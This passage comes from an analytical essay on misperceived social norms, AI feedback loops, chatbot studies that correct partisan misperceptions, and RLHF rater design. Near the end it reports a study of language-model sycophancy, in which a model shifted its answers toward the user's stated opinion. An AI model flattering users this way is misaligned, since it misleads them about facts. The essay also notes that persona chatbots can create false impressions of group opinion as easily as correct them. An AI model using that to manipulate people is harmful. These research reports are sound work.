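If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time, and faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

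To test the second prediction, they used a regression kink design, which fits one smooth curve to the data before an update and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly where the curves meet. Most outside influences, such as a gradual change in who uses chatbots, should change the slope slowly, so an abrupt change on the day of the update suggests that the update caused it. For value-laden concepts, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. On other measures of diversity, the results for the later GPT-3.5 update were inconsistent.

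A kink can have other causes, such as a school term starting that week or a change to the website. Two of the three updates have the same January date in their names, so if the website adopted them at about the same time, a single outside event could have affected both. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap.

An update may also make a model better at some tasks, more likely to refuse requests or different in tone, and people may respond by asking about different things. This could happen even if the developers had added no new human data, so a real kink in the trend wouldn't show that people were getting their own views back. A smooth trend would be hard to interpret too, because there would be no kink if the model had already reached performative stability.

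Qiu and colleagues tried to address some of these problems by following the heaviest 1% of users individually. They controlled for each person's identity, language, message length and several other factors, then tested whether diversity was lower after more updates. The estimate was negative in all six regressions but statistically significant in only two. Those two used measures that ignore how closely topics are related, so the researchers treat them as secondary. The regression for the main measure, based on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. All six regressions use the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

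The measure counts what people write about, whatever their position on it. Two people who mention abortion add the same concept to the data even if they disagree about it. Measured diversity could therefore fall while disagreement grows, or rise because people write about more subjects even as they all come to agree on them.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the WildChat analysis. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and call for randomised trials. *Martingale Score* (2025), a later paper that shares two authors with theirs, still states only that feedback loops "may lead to" the lock-in of false beliefs.

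### Does AI make writing and opinions more alike?

Research on writing gives the clearest signs of convergence, mostly in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that AI systems make writing simpler and more uniform but leave its core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that an author's native language has become harder to detect in academic abstracts since these systems appeared. Having a model rewrite every abstract weakened the traces further, though the paper treats this as an upper bound because many researchers use such tools selectively or not at all. Convergence in style does little to sustain a misperceived norm, because readers can still recognize a complaint about heavy drinking when the prose is blander.

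Changes in content matter more, and Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found some in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question. However, the participants decided how much to use it. About half of those with access wrote most of their essay themselves, and 12 refused to have it write any of the text. People with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let the model write for them, so the random assignment doesn't settle what caused the neutrality.

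A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models made larger changes than the students did, and their changes mostly went in the same direction, while the students' varied. This happened even when the models were instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

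Edits like this could make the opinions people express drift from the ones they hold privately, even if no one is afraid to speak, and the next model would be trained on the edited text. How often this happens depends on whether people check the edits. The experiment didn't test that, because the students never saw the edits.

Evidence from public discussion is weaker. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), a researcher retracts his own finding that AI had narrowed what conservatives say more than what progressives say. His original measure had been tracking comment length. With a better measure, he found no such narrowing in six million comments and no special change when ChatGPT was released. The two groups had become more alike, but before ChatGPT's release. He warns that other studies use similar methods, but notes that the effect might exist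 elsewhere or be too small for his data to reveal.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares changes in political comments after ChatGPT's release with those in a comparison group, and concludes that liberal and conservative authors moved further apart rather than converging. But nearly all of the difference comes from the comparison group. Among active liberal authors, the comparison group's average score changed by 0.0021, while the score of the authors exposed to ChatGPT's release changed by about 0.0001. The conclusion therefore relies heavily on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT's release.

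### How much AI-written text returns to the web

The loop closes only if AI-influenced text reaches later models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI-generated text is on the web, using 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. AI detectors make mistakes, so the researchers used pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often they miss AI writing.

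By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that an AI system had written or edited. This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which many other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central ones.

The share of training text that comes from AI systems could be quite different. A page counts in full even if a model only edited it, and developers filter the web and weight some sources more than others. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the two least central groups of sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Such sites probably contain little about student drinking or working wives. Forums and comment sections matter more for norms, but Visokay and colleagues don't report on them separately.

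The estimate also doesn't show whose opinions the text contains. A person may have used a model to polish a view she holds, or a company may have published a model's own account of what people think. Only the second clearly feeds the model's account of a norm back to it, although Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest that polishing can also change a view. The AI share of new pages is presumably above 24%, because the archive contains many pages from before ChatGPT. For comparison, the stalled cascade in the earlier illustration became permanent only if AI systems repeated the old norm in at least 62.5% of new text.

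Some researchers already describe the loop as a fact. USC Dornsife quotes the psychologist Morteza Dehghani as saying that models' outputs become part of shared knowledge and then train the next generation of models, so that "the cycle reinforces itself." *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, lists the narrowing of publicly expressed ideas among seven risks it describes as already visible to varying degrees. It also points out that officials have used the care and fluency of public comments as a rough guide to how invested people are in an issue, and that AI ghostwriting makes this guide unreliable. These arguments are reasonable, but neither source measures a complete loop.

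### What a decisive study would have to measure

None of this research measured a perception gap, and lower diversity is a poor measure of one. If private support for calmer parties on the imaginary campus rose from 70% to 95% and everyone noticed, opinion would be less diverse but nobody would be mistaken. Diversity of opinion also wouldn't change if private support stayed at 70% while perceived support fell from 70% to 40%, even though most students would then underestimate support.

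No published study seems to have measured private opinion, perceived norms and AI use in the same people over time. Such a panel study should cover norms that people are known to misjudge, in both directions, including some that are changing. It should also include a few norms that people judge correctly, to show how much answers vary for other reasons.

In each round, participants would give their own opinion in confidence, then answer the questions from the missing experiment on chatbot users, about what others think and what they themselves would say publicly. The researchers would need records of what participants asked their chatbots and read in reply, since people may not remember. They would also need to ask the chatbots the same questions in every round, because a new version may describe the norm differently.

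*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could help with the timing. It prompts people to evaluate an AI conversation when the conversation happens, and again when the tool detects a later event that may be related. A student could answer once after asking an AI about drinking and again after the next party. Gebreegziabher and colleagues caution that such an event doesn't prove that the person acted on the conversation.

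Observation alone would not be enough to show the feedback loop, because people who often ask chatbots about norms may be lonelier or less sure of themselves than others. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could run randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers. One group could see the ordinary answers, and the other could see the same answers without claims about other people's opinions. This would isolate the effect of those claims without requiring researchers to invent false ones. Researchers should assign whole halls of residence to each version, because a student who keeps her doubts to herself also affects what her neighbours believe.

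| Possible result | Private opinion of students who see ordinary answers, compared with the other group | Their perceived norm, compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| The misperceived norm comes true | Moves further towards the perceived norm | Stays closer to the original misperception |
| The norm's change stalls | Changes by the same amount | Catches up with private opinion more slowly |
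| Opinions converge without entrenchment | Varies less from student to student | Is equally accurate |
| The chatbot corrects the misperception | Differs little | Is more accurate |

The study would have to be fairly large. If students' guesses about campus opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 250 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the average guess. Detecting a difference between 30% and 35% in private approval would take nearly 1,400 per group. Assigning whole halls instead of individual students could double both numbers, even if students in the same hall were only slightly more alike than students in general. A study that measured only perceived norms would need far fewer students, but it could not detect internalisation.

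The panel would also have to run through at least one major model update, and even then it would cover only the links from answers to behaviour. To test the link back to training data, the researchers could collect each group's posts, with permission, and train two copies of the same small model, one on each group's posts. They would then ask both copies how many students approve of heavy drinking. If the copy trained on the ordinary-answer group's posts overstated approval more than the other copy did, the loop would have completed one cycle on one campus.

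## Could AI systems correct misperceived norms, and should they?

A student who wonders whether others share her misgivings about drinking can ask a chatbot without them finding out. If someone has surveyed the campus confidentially, the chatbot can report what students said. An AI system might therefore reveal hidden agreement better than her friends, who keep their doubts to themselves, or her social media feed, which shows only people who post. Powdthavee and Geiger found that models can predict how people misjudge each other on climate action, so models already have some of the necessary information.

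On some topics, an AI system wouldn't have to be very accurate to give people a better picture of what others think than their friends and feeds do. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyses a large American survey. Democrats, Republicans and independents all underestimated how many Americans worried about climate change and how many supported four policies to address it. The errors ranged from about 17 percentage points (Democrats, on worry) to about 42 (Republicans who watch Fox News, on support for putting renewable energy on public land). Democrats presumably have many friends who support these policies, but they still underestimated that support.

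People also seem more willing to hear unwelcome opinions from a machine than from a person. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 608 American partisans repeatedly chose between talking about immigration with the other side for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for some number of minutes. They had to go through with their last choice. On average, they found three minutes with a live opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflecting on death, and three minutes with a chatbot playing an opponent as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes.

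### Chatbots that play the other side

In a second study, Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether such conversations correct beliefs. They asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to rate six statements about green consumption from 1 to 5, and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Participants then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to answer as a typical member of that party but had no script. Afterward, they guessed again. Before the conversation, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much more accurate. After the conversation, guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and Democrats improved more than Republicans.

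The chatbot helped even though its own answers were inaccurate. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the six items, but the chatbot averaged 3.08 when answering as a Republican. Real Democrats averaged 4.15, and the chatbot averaged 4.58 when answering as a Democrat. It exaggerated both parties' positions, but Democrats' guesses about Republicans had been even less accurate. On the λ scale, where 0 is private opinion and 1 is the misperception, the simulated Republican would fall between the two. A model that has partly learned a misperception can therefore still help people who hold it fully, though it might mislead someone who already knew the truth.

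This study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice. The studies with control groups measured feelings and behaviour. Democrats who had talked with a simulated Republican about the environment rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In another study, 67% of participants who had discussed immigration with a simulated opponent then chose to talk to a real one rather than reflect on death, compared with 61% of the control group. In the last study, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by about 10 points immediately, but a week later the increase was only about 1 point and no longer statistically significant on the planned test. The follow-up didn't measure beliefs, so it doesn't show how long a corrected belief lasts.

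Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, did measure how long beliefs about others lasted. Each of their 1,983 American participants chose an issue, wrote down a position on it, and estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with that position. GPT-4.1 then played either an ally from the participant's party or an opponent from the other party, and either agreed or disagreed. Compared with participants who talked to an ally who agreed, those who talked to an opponent who agreed placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position, and those who talked to an ally who disagreed placed their own party 5.4 points further away. Participants' own positions hardly changed.

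At least four weeks later, only the second of these effects remained, at 3.9 points. It is also more relevant to pluralistic ignorance, because it concerns people's own group. If someone follows the party line because all their allies seem to, they have now learnt that at least one ally might not follow it. A single remaining effect could be due to chance, but this one was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

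Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's party and opinion, and participants revised their perception of the party to match. The chatbot did not need to be accurate to have this effect, so the same technique can create a misperception as easily as it can correct one.

Both teams asked people what they thought others' opinions were, before and after a chatbot conversation. The missing experiment on chatbot users would do the same. But the chatbots in these studies played members of a group. A worried student is more likely to ask an ordinary assistant what the group thinks, and neither study tested that.

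A chatbot can also improve relations between opponents without telling either side anything about the other. In two experiments with 1,035 people, Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, had chatbots argue against participants' most polarised political views. Participants' views became less extreme, and chatbots that listened actively also made them feel warmer towards human opponents. That may be welcome, but it doesn't correct a perception gap. In the conversations Lira Luttges and colleagues analysed, the simulated opponents differed from the control chatbots mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they were.

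It is less clear whether a chatbot corrects people better than the sources they already have. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) studied factual beliefs about which personal actions reduce emissions most. Among 1,201 people concerned about climate change, those who talked to a chatbot with relevant data in its instructions ranked the actions more accurately than those who did nothing, but not clearly better than those who searched the web. An ordinary chatbot made almost no difference. The paper also cites two earlier experiments in which ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change. About 36% of the effect remained after a month in one, and none after two weeks in the other. Survey results on what colleagues think might likewise correct misperceptions as well on a web page as in a chat, if people look for them.

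### Showing a group what it agrees on

An AI system can also collect a group's opinions and report them back to its members. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Participants submit their opinions in writing, one language model drafts group statements, and another predicts which statements participants would endorse. Participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the AI's statements outperformed those of human mediators in a large British study.

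AI mediation could expose pluralistic ignorance directly if everyone submits an honest opinion. Employees who each thought they were alone in accepting long paternity leave might read a statement in favour of it and see everyone endorse it. But people can endorse a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" the system seeks as propositions people accept for the purposes of conversation, whether or not they hold them as deep personal beliefs. Employees might therefore accept a statement against long leave because they wrongly think their colleagues disapprove of it. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the system also doesn't inform participants about the topic, so it wouldn't correct them by citing a survey.

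A single statement can also hide how many people disagree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be structured to end in agreement. Pol.is, an online tool, avoids this problem by using participants' votes to map where they agree and disagree. That seems better suited to correcting misperceived norms, since a hidden majority would show up in the vote count.

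In either case, the system has to collect opinions privately. The agents in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* underestimated private dissent after a conformist discussion. An AI mediator that only followed the open discussion could make the same mistake and announce its wrong estimate to everyone.

A more modest use of AI is to help people talk to each other. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which GPT-3 offered suggestions to people during online conversations about gun regulation. The suggestions improved the conversations and made them less divisive, without changing participants' views on policy. One advantage is that people learn about others' opinions directly from them. But the suggestions would have to preserve a dissenter's point, and the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested did not always do this.

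### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose that an expectant father asks a chatbot whether his colleagues would mind if he took six months' leave. He would like to, but he thinks most of them would disapprove. In this invented case, 70% of employees in his country privately have no objection, up from 50% five years ago, but employees think that only 40% of others feel this way. The chatbot could give any of these answers:

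1. "Long leave is still unusual for fathers, and colleagues may see it as a lack of commitment."
2. "In a confidential survey of 2,000 employees in your country last year, 70% had no objection to a male colleague taking six months."
3. The second answer, followed by: "But they guessed that only 40% of others would say the same. Five years earlier, 50% had no objection."

The first answer is the most likely of the three to entrench the norm. It mixes what fathers do with what colleagues approve of, and gives no date or population. The father can't check it, and it matches what he feared. If he takes two weeks instead, his colleagues will see him as one more father who didn't want long leave.

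He learns from the second answer that he is in the majority. He may still hesitate, because his colleagues might not know this and might act as if everyone disapproved. He also can't tell much about his own office from a national figure. If he has ten colleagues who are typical of the country, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them objects, and that one could be his manager.

The third answer also explains his colleagues' silence, since they are making the same mistake he is. The trend gives him reason to expect even less disapproval by the time he returns. But he has to remember three percentages, and the one that matches his original belief is the wrong one.

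A theoretical model in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (Lin, 2026) helps show why it matters which of these figures he reads. In the model, everyone shares a rough idea of what is appropriate, and each person has a private sense of it. Each person's own opinion combines the two, but their guess about others' opinions stays closer to the shared idea because they can't observe anyone else's private sense. Suppose the shared idea is 10 weeks of leave, people's private sense averages 20 weeks, and both count equally. Their own opinions then average 15 weeks, but on average they guess that others would say 12.5.

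Guesses about others therefore vary less than opinions. A reader who understands this will treat an extra week in the reported guesses as twice as informative as an extra week in the reported opinions. Lin concludes that a change in a reported perceived norm affects readers more than an equal change in reported private opinion. Real readers may reason less carefully and mistake guesses for opinions. Either way, a chatbot that reports both should clearly label which is which.

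Lin's model also implies that a private answer has less effect than a public one. An employee who reads a survey alone may revise her own view of what is appropriate, but she has no reason to think her colleagues have revised theirs. If the whole office reads it together, she expects their views to change too. Privacy makes it easy to ask a chatbot about a norm, but it may also limit how much the answer can change the norm.

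No published experiment seems to have compared these three kinds of answer. Wadhwa and colleagues' study of Indian health workers suggests that companies shouldn't choose among the three by asking users which they like best. The workers most liked the chatbot that told stories about a fellow worker, although it misled them most often, and least liked the one that cited official guidelines.

### When a correction weakens a useful norm

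Correcting a misperception about women's work helped Saudi husbands act on a view they already held. But some people privately hold views that could harm others if they acted on them, and they may hold back because they expect disapproval.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested what happens when that belief weakens. In 2018, they recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area. Half read that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half read that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true. Participants could then earn a dollar by letting the researchers donate to an organisation that campaigns against immigration. A description of the organisation quoted its founder as writing that European-American culture needed a European-American majority to survive. Half of the participants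 learnt that the researchers would publish the results only as percentages. The wording for the other half suggested that people from their area might see their individual decisions.

| What participants read | Donated when the decision was private | Donated when others might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump did not change private donations, so there is no sign that it made anyone more hostile to immigrants. But it removed people's reluctance to donate where others might see. Participants who read it estimated, on average, that 50% of Pittsburgh voters held anti-immigrant views, compared with 43% among those who didn't read it. The researchers asked for these estimates only after the donation, so some participants may have raised theirs to justify it.

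Observers also penalised people less for expressing such views when the views seemed popular. In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave 88 cents on average if the person had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won, and between 78 and 81 cents otherwise. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that someone who publicly expresses a popular view may just be going along with their neighbours, so observers judge them less harshly than someone who expresses an unpopular view and probably means it.

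The Pittsburgh experiment did not directly correct a misperceived norm. Participants never learnt how many of their neighbours held anti-immigrant views, and the paper compares the two groups' guesses with each other, not with the real share. In a further experiment, the researchers directly varied how popular anti-Muslim views appeared and found a similar pattern.

In both Riyadh and Pittsburgh, people became more willing to act on a view they already held once it seemed more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on the view. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that in 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated other white people's support for racial segregation. Correcting that mistake could have weakened racism, whereas the news about Trump made it easier to express hostility to immigrants. The researchers take no position on whether overcoming conformity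 is good for society. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute lists the effects of corrections on people's welfare among the open questions in its summary of Bursztyn and Yang's review.

### Wrong figures and real majorities

A correction can also be wrong. A chatbot might misquote a survey or apply a national figure to a village. The survey itself may be misleading, because people don't always answer honestly even when nobody they know will see their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues cite evidence that American college graduates understate their support for immigration restrictions when researchers ask them directly. Employees might similarly overstate their support for paternity leave to sound modern.

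If the true share is above 55%, the survey's 70% is still closer to it than the expectant father's own guess of 40%. A list experiment like the one in Saudi Arabia could help check whether the share is that high.

Even an accurate figure for how many people approve of a practice doesn't show whether the practice is right, because a majority can be wrong. If someone asks whether a practice is wrong and a chatbot replies with a percentage, it has answered a different question and may give the impression that it has settled the moral one.

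Publishing the figure also puts pressure on the 30% of employees who do object to long leave. Once they know they are outnumbered, some may stop voicing their objections, as the spiral of silence predicts. They may have a valid concern about who covers the absent father's work, and the office would be worse off if nobody raised it.

### Report, correct or stay out of it?

One policy is to report public opinion neutrally when people ask. Users can then decide what to do with the information, and developers don't have to judge which norms should survive. But the choice of which facts to report can still influence people. Everyone in the Pittsburgh study read a true statement in neutral language, yet the rate of public donations was 13 percentage points higher with one statement than with the other. A chatbot has to make similar choices, such as whether to quote a local or a national figure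 and whether to mention the trend.

Another policy is to correct misperceptions without being asked. People who misjudge others rarely know that they should ask. A husband who is sure that his neighbours disapprove of working wives has no reason to check, so a chatbot that waits for the question won't help him. The difficulty is choosing what to correct. If developers correct only the misperceptions they dislike, users will have good reason to suspect bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had reason to think it was politically biased.

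A third policy is to avoid statements about consensus on contested matters and discuss only the reasons on each side. This protects users from bad surveys and from mistaking numbers for arguments. But it leaves existing misperceptions in place, and users may still infer a norm from the advice they get. Developers would also need to know which matters are contested, and pluralistic ignorance can make a matter look contested when most people agree on it. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* reanalyses a survey in which 80% of Americans supported putting renewable energy on public land, but the average guess was that only about 44% did.

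The best policy depends on the question. When a user asks "Would my colleagues mind?", the question is about other people's views, so the best answer is a survey figure with its date, population and limits. When a user asks "Is it wrong?", the AI system should give reasons. Correcting people unasked makes most sense when a good confidential survey exists, the user is about to make a decision based on a mistaken belief about others, and the decision would not harm anyone else. Judging harm is a moral decision, so developers who adopt this rule should say so publicly.

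A Pittsburgh resident who asks a chatbot how many of his neighbours share his hostility to immigrants should still get an honest answer. The next election might reveal the answer anyway, and people who catch a chatbot hiding one figure will trust it less about others. But the chatbot doesn't need to bring up the figure if he doesn't ask.

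## How could training separate private values from perceived norms?

A chatbot can report private opinion and perceived norms separately only if its developers can tell them apart. That depends largely on what they ask the people who rate its answers. Suppose a rater reads an answer that says it is fine for teachers to have visible tattoos. Developers can ask whether she agrees, whether she thinks most people would agree, or both. If they ask only whether the answer is appropriate, her reply could reflect her own opinion or her sense of what most people think.

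### What rating instructions ask for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might play. They can stand in for the developers, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or decide on the public's behalf as a sort of "mini-legislature". The wording of a question can favour one of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the developers' view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for a perceived norm.

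Real instructions are often vaguer. In 2022, OpenAI told the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure that its outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could apply company policy, her own standards or the community's, and may not notice that she has a choice. He suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree. OpenAI's hiring process favoured the company's view, because its researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off for applicants. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Those instructions allow a rater to give her own opinion or to go by what most people would say.

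Some newer projects explicitly ask for private opinions. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared chatbot answers under the heading "Personal Opinion Only". The instructions told them not to consider "what you think the company or others might value". These comparisons can't reveal a perception gap because people weren't also asked what they thought others valued.

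Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied both private values and perceived norms in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore described their values and answered questions about situations in areas such as family and work. They answered once for themselves and once for their community, reporting what they believed it expects "even when you personally disagree". The two sets of values were similar but not the same. The researchers also had language models simulate members of each culture. In nearly all of the cultures, the simulated values were closer to the values people attributed to their community than to their own.

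This is some of the most direct evidence that models pick up perceived norms, but it isn't conclusive. Asking a model to play a member of a culture may lead it to reproduce the culture's public image. The simulated people were also too alike. If people's perceptions of their community vary less than their own values do, that similarity alone could bring the simulations closer to the perceptions.

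### The case for each target

A system that will tell people what others think is better trained on raters' own views than on their guesses about other people's. If each rater reports her own view, the average can be right even when all of them misjudge one another. But raters may not be honest, especially if they suspect they will lose work for disagreeing with the company. They may also have no settled view to report.

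Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unconsidered answers in two existing datasets. In one, a rater scored the same exchange, in which a user and a chatbot say hello, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Raters with no view of their own may give the answer they think most people would give, so asking for a personal opinion can still produce a perceived norm.

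Developers could drop inconsistent raters, but this would also change the norm the model learns. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering produces better models. They recommend at least repeating a few items to check how stable raters' answers are.

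Choosing between two answers also reveals little about why someone chose. When Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) makes the same criticism of preference labels and adds that people develop their values partly by putting them into words. In a trial with five computer science students, setting out the decisions behind an answer helped participants notice considerations that ranking answers had not raised. One realised how much they cared that a chatbot should not present itself as human.

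Perceived norms are the better target when a system has to predict how people will react. For example, a head teacher might ask a chatbot to help her tell parents about a new teacher with tattooed arms. Most of the parents may not mind the tattoos, but if they believe that the others do, some may complain at the next meeting to show that they share the school's standards. A model trained only on their private opinions would not predict these complaints. Yao and colleagues also consider asking people about their community an efficient way to learn widely recognised expectations, though they warn that the answers may repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in people's own values.

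Private values and perceived norms serve different purposes, so it makes sense to collect both and label them. This fits Coyne's main recommendation to split rating into separate dimensions and design the process for each. He also argues that when developers want to know what a community thinks, they should record the share of raters who hold each view. If 45% of raters accept tattooed teachers, for example, a majority vote would record only a "no".

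Asking every rater both what they think and what they believe other people think would roughly double the work, but a sample may be enough. For example, developers could add the question about other people to a random 1,000 out of 10,000 judgements. That would show whether the raters as a group misjudge one another, but it would not identify the individual answers on which they do.

### How to ask about sensitive opinions

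Confidentiality helps only if people believe in it. Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, protects them even if they don't trust the interviewer. Each person rolls a die that nobody else can see. On a 1 they answer yes, on a 6 they answer no, and on any other number they tell the truth. Suppose 40% answer yes. The die forced a sixth of all respondents to say yes, and two-thirds answered truthfully, so the real share is

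$$p = \frac{0.40 - 1/6}{4/6} = 0.35$$

About a quarter of the people who said yes don't hold the view, so a yes doesn't prove that a person holds it. To be as precise as a direct question, the survey in this example needs about 2.4 times as many people. Its estimate will also be wrong if people ignore the die and give the safe answer.

List experiments, like the one Bursztyn and colleagues ran in Saudi Arabia, hide individual answers by asking people only how many statements they agree with, and are even less precise. If 500 people agree with an average of 1.9 out of three harmless statements, and another 500 agree with 2.6 when the list also includes "Teachers may have visible tattoos", then estimated support for the added statement is about 70%. The margin of error could easily be 12 points either way, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. The list must also include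 something that most people reject, because anyone who agrees with all four statements reveals their answer to the added one.

Developers don't seem to have used either method to find out what raters privately think. Both estimate a group's average, so they suit a survey on a few contested norms better than the rating of thousands of chatbot answers.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty instead of hiding the answer. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn one score for the accuracy of the prediction and another for the answer itself:

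$$\text{answer score} = \log \frac{\text{actual share giving that answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 45% of residents in an imaginary town accept tattooed teachers, but the average prediction is 25%. (The average is a geometric mean, but an ordinary one is close enough here.) A resident who reports accepting them scores log(0.45/0.25), or about 0.59, and one who reports not accepting them scores log(0.55/0.75), or about −0.31.

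Residents don't know these results when they answer, so their incentive to be honest has to come from what they expect the results to be. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think it is. Suppose that residents who accept tattooed teachers guess that 35% of the town does, and the rest guess 17%. Someone in the first group expects the true figure to be about 35% and the average prediction to be lower, so she expects her honest answer to be rewarded. Someone in the second group expects the same for his honest answer. This reasoning holds only if the group is large and most others answer honestly. It also fails if everyone makes the same guess whatever their own view, so the method needs some false consensus effect alongside the pluralistic ignorance.

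Some evidence suggests that the payments work on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies that mainly asked participants whether they recognised things such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. Participants whose pay depended on their scores made fewer false claims. However, admitting to not knowing a brand is much easier than admitting to an unpopular opinion, and the payment doesn't hide the answer.

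### The truth serum on a language model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the serum to train a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, with the model's own answers in place of people's. They gave it a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion about it, and sampled 64 responses. Each contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the responses against one another and trained the model towards those that scored highly, without telling it which answers were correct.

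Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. After training, this fell to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. The method did about as well as two existing methods that use correct answers, and better than another, but needed considerably more computing.

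The result concerns flattery, not misperceived norms. Mytsyk and colleagues explain that the score draws out what the model already believes, which may not be true. If its training text taught it that most people object to tattooed teachers, the serum could make it repeat that more firmly. The predictions may not be essential, because a related method that gives extra reward for rarer answers but asks for no predictions had much the same effect. So this trial doesn't show that the serum can separate private opinions from perceived norms in a model. Nobody seems to have trained a language model on human ratings collected with the serum.

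### What a "surprisingly popular" answer means

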